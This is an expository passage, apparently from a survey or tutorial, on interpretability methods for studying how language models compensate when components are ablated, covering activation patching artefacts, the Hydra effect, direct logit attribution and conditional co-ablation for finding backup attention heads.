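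The position of a patch matters because the same information may enter at several places in the text. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched between two versions of a film review that differed in an adjective and a verb. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word's position alone moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the other word was still available to the model. Surviving performance of this kind resembles compensation, but it can occur without any component changing its behaviour in response to the damage.

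Patching between two prompts can reveal only components that behave differently on them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of two prompts that ask which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country. Zhang and Nanda also found that results depended on the choice of prompts in the Mary and John task. When they altered the second "John", most measures detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads, but when they altered the first two names instead, almost every variant detected all three.

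The output measure can hide components that oppose the right answer. Zhang and Nanda restored heads one at a time after a corruption that had already lowered the probability of the right name to 3%. Restoring an opposing head could lower it by at most another three percentage points, and one of the two known opposing heads did not stand out. The logit difference has no such floor and detected both, but it ignores any component that raises the logits of both names equally. The KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after, also captures changes to other words. Probability is a poor choice for studying compensation, since a head that opposes the answer may compensate by opposing it less when the signal is removed.

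### Activations that never occur on real inputs

Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with name swaps suggests that noise can disrupt the mechanism being studied. On intact prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reversed the roles of the two names but preserved this pattern. Adding noise to the same token left 26% of the attention on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the heads that steer the Name Movers. This recovered the entire logit difference after a name swap, but only about half after noise.

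Zhang and Nanda consider this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism in addition to removing information. The choice of replacement also changed where facts seemed to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping the subject for a similar one did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, the swaps gave the sharper peak.

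Interventions more careful than noise can also produce unnatural activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three: adding the average difference between two classes of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and patching a trained subspace. All three produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another.

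Values that are each natural can combine into an unnatural state. For example, suppose the activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

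Such a departure may be harmless. If the next layer's weights map the change to zero, it has no effect downstream. The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output after an intervention. In one of their examples, three units add up to a score, and a positive score means "yes". The natural "yes" inputs activate either the first or the second unit, while the "no" inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the "no" inputs changes the answer to "yes", as predicted, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural "yes" input activates.

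A patch that seems harmless in one context can also change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues constructed an example in which a second signal was too weak to change the answer by itself but changed it after the patch. Testing every possible context for such effects is not feasible.

B is also a hidden pathway by their definition, so an unnatural state is not in itself a reason to reject a finding of compensation. Such a finding shows how the network responds to the damage, but not how it works when intact.

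### The subspace-patching dispute

Many signals do not correspond to single neurons, so researchers often patch along a direction. They replace only the part of an activation vector that lies along that direction with the corresponding part from another prompt. Distributed alignment search, a common way to find such a direction, trains it so that the patch produces a chosen output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that the patch can produce the chosen output by activating a dormant pathway, an effect they call an interpretability illusion.

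Their example is a network that copies its input through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output does not depend on h₁. It could depend on h₂, but h₂ is zero for every input, so only h₃ determines the output. Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The network therefore appears to store its input along the patched direction, although h₃ has not changed.

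They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task, so that patching it made the model act as if "Mary" and "John" had swapped places. This reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation increased the logit difference by 8%. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

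A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, where a reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the Name Mover Heads. Patching the whole residual stream at that point reduced the logit difference by 123.6%.

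Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test and to the word "illusion". In the small network, they split the direction of h₃ into a part that affects the output and a part that the output weights map to zero. Patching only the first part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the unit that carries the signal.

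This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescale each part to unit length before patching. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output uses only one direction of its hidden layer. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in the small network, which supports the broader objection. The test can measure more in GPT-2's MLP layer, whose output weights can use up to 768 directions.

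The other objection is about the strength of the evidence. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in their original paper that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by about half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both arguments are partly convincing, but neither establishes what the layer does naturally. For a study of compensation, it matters more that the patch made the layer send a strong signal about name position that it normally sends only weakly, because any downstream response would be to that artificial signal.

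A later analysis by Tanyel and Ayvaz uses the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place as a reference, which requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. Patching the MLP direction has an effect about 55 percentage points larger than patching its whole layer. The effect of patching the residual-stream direction, the supposed success, is also larger than that of patching the whole stream, by 17 points.

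They attribute most such excess to the training objective, because distributed alignment search usually keeps rewarding a larger effect. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of switching the whole prompt removed most of the excess in the last state before the output. However, a direction can be misleading even if its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole state. In the copying network, patching the misleading direction gives 5, the same as patching all three hidden units.

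### Checking for artefacts

Repeating the ablation with several replacement values shows whether a downstream response depends on one particular choice. Across the replacements tried at x = 1, B rises as A falls further below its normal value but does not respond when A is above it. No single ablation could reveal this pattern. The values also need testing on several inputs, because mean ablation does not reveal B's response at x = 1, but at x = 1.5 it leaves A 1 below its normal value and B rises to 0.75. Researchers can also vary the strength of the disturbance in small steps.

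The altered activations can be compared with the range recorded on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues use the distance between two natural samples as the baseline, so that ordinary variation does not count as a departure. The comparison has to include combinations of values, because values that occur separately may never occur together, as with A = 1 and x = 1 in the data of the three-unit network. Downstream units that become active only after the intervention are also worth listing, since they may be artefacts or backups. Checking whether they respond to milder or more natural disturbances helps to tell which.

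In one experiment with trained subspaces, Grant and colleagues penalized departures from the natural distribution. The penalty made the departures smaller without lowering the rate at which patches had the intended effect. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

Random interventions measure how much effect any disturbance would have. They need to match the real intervention in whatever might explain the result by itself, such as the size of the change, the layer and the number of components. If a supposed backup responds just as strongly when the experimenter adds a random vector of the same length at the same place, its response is not specific to the missing signal. A trained direction needs a stricter control, because training can find an effective direction almost anywhere. Makelov and colleagues ran such a control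 by searching for a direction in a layer with random weights, and they still found an effective one.

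## Measuring how much the rest of the network compensates

Measuring compensation takes two runs of the network on the same input. In the first run, the experimenter leaves everything intact and records the logits, the output of every component and the divisor in the final normalisation. Each component's output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix with the divisor held fixed, gives its direct contribution to a chosen logit. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. In the second run, the experimenter ablates one component, lets everything downstream respond, and records the same quantities, still using the divisor from the intact run. Then

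compensation = change in the output − change in the ablated component's direct contribution

Compensation is the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect. If nothing downstream responds, the two effects are equal and compensation is zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* calls the output in that case the no-response baseline, and measures compensation as the gap between this baseline and the ablated network's actual output.

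The changes in downstream components' contributions show where the compensation came from. They add up to the total compensation, apart from a remainder caused by the change in the divisor. Earlier components and other heads in the same layer should contribute exactly the same amount in both runs, so any difference there points to a mistake in the experiment.

For the three-unit network with x = 1, the two runs look like this:

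| | Intact | A set to zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| y | 1.5 | 1.125 | −0.375 |

Removing A takes away 2, but the output falls by only 0.375. Compensation is therefore −0.375 − (−2) = 1.625, of which B supplies 1.5 and C supplies 0.125. B and C account for all of the compensation because the network has no normalisation.

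### Interpreting the sign

Positive compensation means that the downstream response raised the output. Whether this counts as repair depends on what the ablated component was doing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, compensation is about 0.3. The other rows of this table are invented variations on their example:

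| Change in direct contribution | Change in output | Compensation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No response |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Partial compensation |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Overcorrection |
| −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for losing an opponent |

In overcorrection, the response is larger than the loss, and the model does better without the component than with it. Rushing and Nanda use the term "downstream breakage" for the opposite case, in which later components perform worse because they depended on the missing signal. The head in the last row lowered the correct token's logit. Removing it raises the logit, so a response that offsets the change has to be negative. Compensation is also negative in the three-unit network when A rises from 2 to 3. The output rises by 0.75 instead of 1, and the compensation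 of −0.25 comes entirely from C.

The result is also a net figure. If some later heads together contribute 0.6 more after the ablation, while an MLP layer that relied on the ablated head contributes 0.4 less, the formula gives 0.2. Detecting both changes requires looking at each component's contribution separately.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues made this kind of measurement for every attention and MLP layer of a Chinchilla-family language model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They found compensation even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and so could encourage a network to develop backups. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the origin of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues' result shows that dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may still contribute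 in models that used it.

The 1,209 prompts tested recall of facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, the researchers measured the logit of the intact model's most likely token, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any shift common to all tokens, which would not affect the probabilities. The researchers used resample ablation on one layer at a time, with replacement values from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements reduced the layer's direct contribution to about zero, but their individual effects varied so much that a single draw would have been a poor measurement.

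McGrath and colleagues compared how much each layer adds to the logit with how much removing that layer lowers it. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, though one would expect them to agree throughout the network. To find out why, they measured how each layer's contribution changed after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than it had in the intact run, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the favoured token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

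McGrath and colleagues describe these selected examples as "largely anecdotal", so they repeated the measurement for every layer and every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relationship depended on depth. Early layers have almost no direct effect, although removing them does a lot of damage, and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond. In the layers between, larger direct effects came with larger responses. The relationship was strongest at attention layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

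That figure measures how predictable the network's response was, not what share of the loss it restored. A network that restored exactly a tenth of every loss would score 100%. The slope of the line measures the size of the response. It was below 1 for every attention layer after the 13th, so on average the later layers restored less than the ablation had removed. McGrath and colleagues put the restored share at approximately 70% for the middle layers, where the effects were strongest.

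The source of the response also shifted with depth. After earlier layers were ablated, other attention layers supplied a considerable part of it. By layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that now suppressed the token less. The Hydra is therefore a poor metaphor for the most regular response in the study, which involved very little regrowth.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads rather than whole layers. Instead of prompts about facts, they used The Pile, a broad collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. They studied several sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. The Pythia and GPT-2 experiments generally used a million tokens, and the others used fewer. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next in the text, whether or not it was the model's top prediction.

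The replacement values came from unrelated passages, so an ablated head would promote the right token only by chance. Its direct contribution therefore fell to nearly zero, and for convenience Rushing and Nanda often used the head's contribution before ablation as an estimate of the drop.

Most heads contribute much to the right answer on only a few tokens, so an average over all the text would include many tokens on which a head does almost nothing. For each head, Rushing and Nanda selected the 2% of tokens on which its direct contribution was highest. Because these contributions support the right answer, positive compensation on these tokens means that the network offset a loss. The selection excludes the other 98% of tokens, where a head may still have important effects through other components.

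Many heads in the later layers of these models showed positive compensation on the selected tokens. The compensation was seldom complete, so ablating a head usually left a small but noticeable loss. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were partly compensated for. This model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so the last MLP doesn't receive those heads' output, and only the final normalisation can compensate.

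The results for single tokens were much less consistent. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. The network appeared to compensate for two of the heads on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens the compensation was far smaller than the loss, and on others it was so large that removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Another head, in layer 20, had large direct contributions that had no clear relation to the change in the output. Rushing and Nanda thus found the same lack of agreement when removing a single head as the Hydra study had found when removing a whole layer, although they had suspected that the Hydra result arose because removing a whole layer is so drastic.

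This much variation raises the question of whether later components respond to the missing signal or to any disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in an image model depended on the content of the removed block, not on the size of the disturbance. The paper compared removing a block with control disturbances of the same size at the same place. Some controls also matched the size of the change in each channel, but none were related to what the block had computed. This evidence comes from a different kind of network, however.

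### Why averages mislead

Even the three-unit network can produce an average that describes nothing. Suppose an experimenter resamples A at x = 1, drawing its value from the inputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with equal probability:

| Value of A | Change in direct contribution | Change in output | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.1875 | +0.8125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0 | +0.1875 | +0.1875 |

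The average compensation is small and positive (0.1875), but a reader can't tell from it that the network offsets 81% of a shortfall and 25% of an excess. We also can't divide it by the average direct loss, because that loss is zero.

Losses in language models rarely cancel so neatly, but they are often close to zero. If a head contributes 0.01 on some token and the rest of the network shifts by 0.2, compensation is 2,000% of the loss, and a few such tokens can dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda found such percentages uninterpretable. When they needed one to estimate how much normalisation contributes, they selected the tokens with high direct contributions and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

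Limiting the range counts overcorrection as exact repair and breakage as no response. It also makes the average ambiguous. An average of 30% could mean that every token recovers 30% of its loss, or that 30% of the tokens recover completely and the others not at all. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this ambiguity in their own estimate. A plot with one point per token avoids the problem. If the horizontal axis shows the head's direct contribution and the vertical axis shows the change in the output, tokens without compensation lie on a descending diagonal, and fully compensated tokens lie on the horizontal axis.

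The 70% figure from the Hydra study may not generalise, because it summarises only the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda's plots show that late heads do not recover a fixed share of their effect.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ablation. A researcher who only wants to know which components belong to a circuit can tolerate some error, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that such a component would still be identified even if compensation hid a large fraction of its effect. Components near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified, since the network may compensate more for some than for others. If the network compensates completely for the loss of a component, the researcher will miss it.

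### The limits of direct logit attribution

The calculation depends entirely on direct contributions, which are most informative for components near the end of the network. For an early component, the unembedding matrix still gives the correct direct effect, but that effect may have little to do with the component's function.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in a four-layer language model. The researchers measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream at later points. They calculated this share as a·b / ||b||², where b is the component's output and a is the state of the stream. For one head in the first layer, the share stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote vectors that pointed against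 the early head's output, and together they cancelled about 91% of it. When the researchers removed the early head's output from the input these heads use to compute their values, the share stayed at 0.91, so most of the cancelling was a response to that output.

Direct logit attribution nevertheless gives the early head a large role in some predictions. One prompt ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly favoured "bottom", which the early head appeared to promote. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution to "bottom" did not change, whereas the same test severely affected the other high-scoring heads. The early head wrote much the same output whatever the text was, and later heads removed most of it.

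Setting this head to zero would remove both its contribution and the opposition to it. The formula would show a lot of compensation, even though the network had lost almost nothing it was using. If the head were resampled instead, the formula would show hardly any compensation, because the head's contribution is nearly the same on every text. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining direct attribution with activation patching.

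They examined one head in one small model, but later layers also cancel earlier output in much larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over roughly 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers of intact models tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors were equally long, the second would remove a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 did not show it, so direct contributions may be a better guide in GPT-2 than in many newer models, even though researchers first noticed compensation there.

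Early layers also tend to represent information in a form that does not fit the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies this matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the network, and its results show how serious the mismatch can be. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the lens's average prediction at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B with the model's average final prediction. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens often ranked the current input token first in more than half of the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the unreliability of the logit lens in early layers as well established.

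Belrose and colleagues improved the readings by training a translation for each layer that predicts the final output from the current state. This tuned lens does not solve the problem for compensation. Because it is trained on intact runs, it reflects what the later layers usually do, and an ablation may change what they do.

The compensation formula can therefore go wrong in either direction for early components. For example, the heads in GPT-2 small that signal a repeated name have no direct effect, so if ablating one of them lowers the output by 2, the formula gives a compensation of −2. This is the loss of the head's normal indirect effect, although it looks like breakage. If another head in a middle layer restores the signal and the output does not fall, the formula gives 0, even though the middle head has prevented all the damage.

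Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why earlier work found compensating components only in late layers. They instead measure a component's contribution by its total effect, which includes its effects through later components. In the intact model, they replace the component's activation with its value on a partner prompt that has the opposite answer, and record how far the margin between the answers falls. They then disturb the upstream signal and repeat the measurement. The difference between the two results is the change in the component's contribution.

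This method needs a separate intervention for every candidate, and the changes in contribution no longer add up to the compensation. Suppose we measure the contributions of B and C in the three-unit network by setting each to zero, before and after removing A. B's contribution rises from 0 to 1.125 and C's from −0.5 to −0.375. These changes sum to 1.25, while the compensation is 1.625, because setting B to zero also removes B's negative effect through C.

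## Finding the components that take over

Explaining how a network compensates for lost components requires finding the components that respond, some of which may do almost nothing in the intact network. Wang and colleagues came across the best-known example while checking their work on GPT-2 small. Their circuit had several heads of each kind, so they removed all three Name Mover Heads at once to see whether they had missed any others.

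They replaced each Name Mover Head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. With those outputs replaced, they used path patching again to measure every other head's direct effect on the logits. They called the eight heads with the largest effect "Backup Name Mover Heads".

The eight heads are grouped together because of their effect on the answer after the knockout, but they behaved differently before it. Four closely resembled Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

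*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a similar knockout with different sentences and with zeros in place of averages. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11% instead of the original 5%. The direct contributions of the heads changed far more:

| | Intact | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

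The backups supply only about half of the increase. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, whose combined effect was against the right name before the knockout and in favor of it afterwards. Some of these heads may simply have stopped counting against it.

### Why tests of the intact network miss a silent backup

Ablating these heads one at a time would have revealed little, because the model can largely do without either group while the other is present. The individual effects of the three Name Movers on the logit difference add up to 0.30, and those of the eight backups to 0.37. Removing all eleven heads together lowers the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the individual effects.

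In a large model it is not even practical to ablate every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the derivative of the output measure with respect to the component's activation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations where this estimate can be close to zero for a component that matters.

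Saturation is one source of error in gradient estimates. An attention weight can be so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in a query or key hardly affects it. If only one key varies, the weight on it is a sigmoid function of its score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. Lowering the score by 12 should therefore lower the weight by 0.03 according to the gradient, but the weight actually falls by 0.995. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

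Gradient estimates can also fail through cancellation, which compensation can cause directly. Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +0.9, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the cancellation depends on a particular layer, blocking the gradient through that layer exposes the effect.

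In three examples from Pythia-12B, attribution patching badly underestimated a neuron's effect and GradDrop corrected the estimate. Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

These corrections can reveal a primary component whose effect is hidden, but not a silent backup, because ablating a silent backup in the intact network has no effect and even a perfect estimate would be zero. Kramár and colleagues can also put an upper limit on the effects of the components they missed, by patching random subsets of those with low scores. But a silent backup falls within any such limit, because the limit applies to the effect of each component alone.

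In the three-unit network, B is 0 for every input, so the difference between its values on two prompts is 0, and the estimate is also 0. The gradient of y with respect to B is 0.75, so y would rise if B rose, but this gradient doesn't measure whether B would rise if A fell.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* contains a proof that even the activation, the gradient and the single-ablation effect taken together can be insufficient. The example is a network whose output contains the signal

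q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 after their removal, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 in the intact network. While q is 1, b has a coefficient of 0, so neither its gradient nor its ablation reveals anything. An unconnected component with the same activation would look identical. Once q is 0, the backup supplies the whole signal and the unconnected component still supplies nothing.

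### Conditional co-ablation

The backup can be detected in the state in which the network uses it. Conditional co-ablation, the method that the paper introduces, starts with a set S of primary components chosen by the analyst and tests every other component twice:

1. Run the intact network and record the logits, z₀.
2. Ablate one candidate u, record the logits, z_u, and restore it. Repeat this for every candidate.
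3. Ablate the whole of S and record the logits, z_S. These are the new reference.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate in turn and record the logits, z_Su.
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown.

The score is

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z₀ − z_u)

where E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift common to all tokens, and the weights make changes to likely tokens count more. The analyst doesn't need to specify the right answer. A component scores about zero if it is irrelevant or if it is equally important in both states.

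The three-unit network has a single output, so the size of the change in y can serve as E. Removing A increases the effect of ablating B from 0 to 1.125 and reduces the effect of ablating C from 0.5 to 0.375, so C's growth is negative even though C also compensates. The ranking therefore places components that become more important above those that compensate by opposing the signal less.

This growth measures an interaction, the amount by which a joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Removing A alone lowers y by 0.375, removing B alone lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 1.5. The interaction between A and B is therefore 1.5 − 0.375 − 0 = 1.125, which equals the growth in B's effect.

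With three primary components, a candidate can have seven interactions: one with each component, one with each pair, and one with all three together. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of these interactions, and conditional co-ablation measures this sum without calculating the seven terms. Shapley values also take interactions into account, but they average over many sets of removed components. For a silent backup, the score is the size of the sum, which can be small even if the individual interactions are large, because they may cancel.

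GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the Name Movers, so the method needs 283 ablated runs for each prompt. With 48 prompts, scoring took about 6 seconds on one graphics card for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How well it finds the backups

The main test used the three Name Movers as S and measured how highly the eight documented backups ranked. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

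| Score | State of the network | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Name Movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact and damaged networks. Making this comparison with gradients works almost as well as with full ablation. Computing a single score in the damaged network alone helps much less.

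A ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still place many non-backups near the top when only 8 of 141 candidates are backups. Conditional co-ablation placed four of the eight backups in its top eight and about six in its top twenty. Some of the other heads near the top may also compensate, since Wang and colleagues chose eight as a cut-off.

Two simple rankings of heads in the intact network perform nearly as well as conditional co-ablation or better. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracks that of the Name Movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96. The proof therefore describes an extreme case. Real backups can be detected in the intact network, and a researcher who knows what the primary heads do can look for heads that behave like them.

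The documented labels also come from a knockout of the Name Movers, which could favour a method that uses the same knockout. The paper therefore defines a second set of five backups using only the intact network. These heads attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

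As another control, the researchers tested whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random triples, they chose the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. When these triples replaced the Name Movers as the primary set, recovery of the backups averaged about 0.40, slightly below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal causes.

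To test whether the selected heads sustain the answer, the researchers removed the Name Movers and froze eight heads at their outputs from the intact network, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets lowered it by 0.27, with large variation.

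But the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest gave 1.36, even though none of them is a documented backup. Freezing can show that a set of heads matters in the damaged network, but not that those heads replace the Name Movers.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The researchers tested four kinds of primary head, each with three forms of prompt, and froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the repair. The scores agreed with these measurements in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

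They also tested eight models from other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more selected by the method. Removing these ten increased the loss more than removing random heads did in every model, by a factor of 6.7 averaged over model families. Selecting heads by their GradDrop scores in the intact network gave a factor of 6.9, so comparing the two states had no clear advantage here. None of these models has a documented list of backups, so the test could measure only the damage.

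### What the analyst must already know

The method requires the analyst to supply the primary set. A partial set can be enough, since recovery was 0.94 with one Name Mover and 0.97 with two. Including unrelated heads is more harmful than leaving out Name Movers. Adding one unrelated head to the three Name Movers reduced recovery to 0.92, and adding four reduced it to 0.74.

The primary set may itself be hard to find, since compensation also hides the importance of its members. Direct contributions are enough to reveal the Name Movers, but the analyst would need other evidence, such as path patching, to find primary components in earlier layers.

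The analyst also has to choose which components to test and which prompts to use to elicit the behaviour. As few as 16 prompts gave a recovery of 0.93, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The choice of components is more limiting, because a search over attention heads would miss any backup in an MLP layer. The tests considered only heads, apart from a check that the method also runs on groups of neurons.

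### When a circuit is complete

Wang and colleagues distinguish two standards for a circuit. It is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it also behaves like the whole model after the same components have been removed from both. For a set K of removed components, the incompleteness score is

|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

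where F is the average logit difference.

Including backup heads does not necessarily improve a circuit's faithfulness. The full circuit of 26 heads differed from the model by 0.46, while a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that oppose the answer differed by only about 0.1. But when the researchers removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, only the model continued to perform the task.

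The circuit is too large to check every possible K. The full circuit did well for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the most damaging sets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So even with eight backups, the circuit does not capture everything the model can do after damage.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a narrower test in which K is always the three Name Movers. It compares how much removing them lowers the logit difference in the circuit and in the model. The gap between the two drops was 0.47 for a circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth reduced the gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented backups and 0.50 for random heads. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects in the damaged network instead reduced it to 0.18, but on average only one of those eight was a documented backup. A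 low gap therefore doesn't show that the right heads were added.

The researchers also compared the effect of removing the Name Movers and the selected heads with that of removing the Name Movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when conditional co-ablation selected the heads, and 1.24 apart when the heads were random. A gap of 0.99 is better but still large, since removing all eleven documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

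### AND, OR and ADDER relations

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this incompleteness to the way components combine. In an AND relation, a receiving component needs all of its inputs. In an OR relation, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER relation, each input adds its own contribution.

Whether a test detects an input depends on where the test starts. One can run the intact prompt and corrupt a single activation, or run a corrupted prompt and restore a single activation. Suppose a component has two inputs, each equal to 1 on the intact prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt:

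| Relation | Corrupt one input in the intact run | Restore one input in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Corrupting one input reveals AND relations, which need both inputs, but misses OR relations, because the other input is still enough. Restoring one input while the other stays corrupted reveals OR relations but misses AND relations. Both tests reveal ADDER relations.

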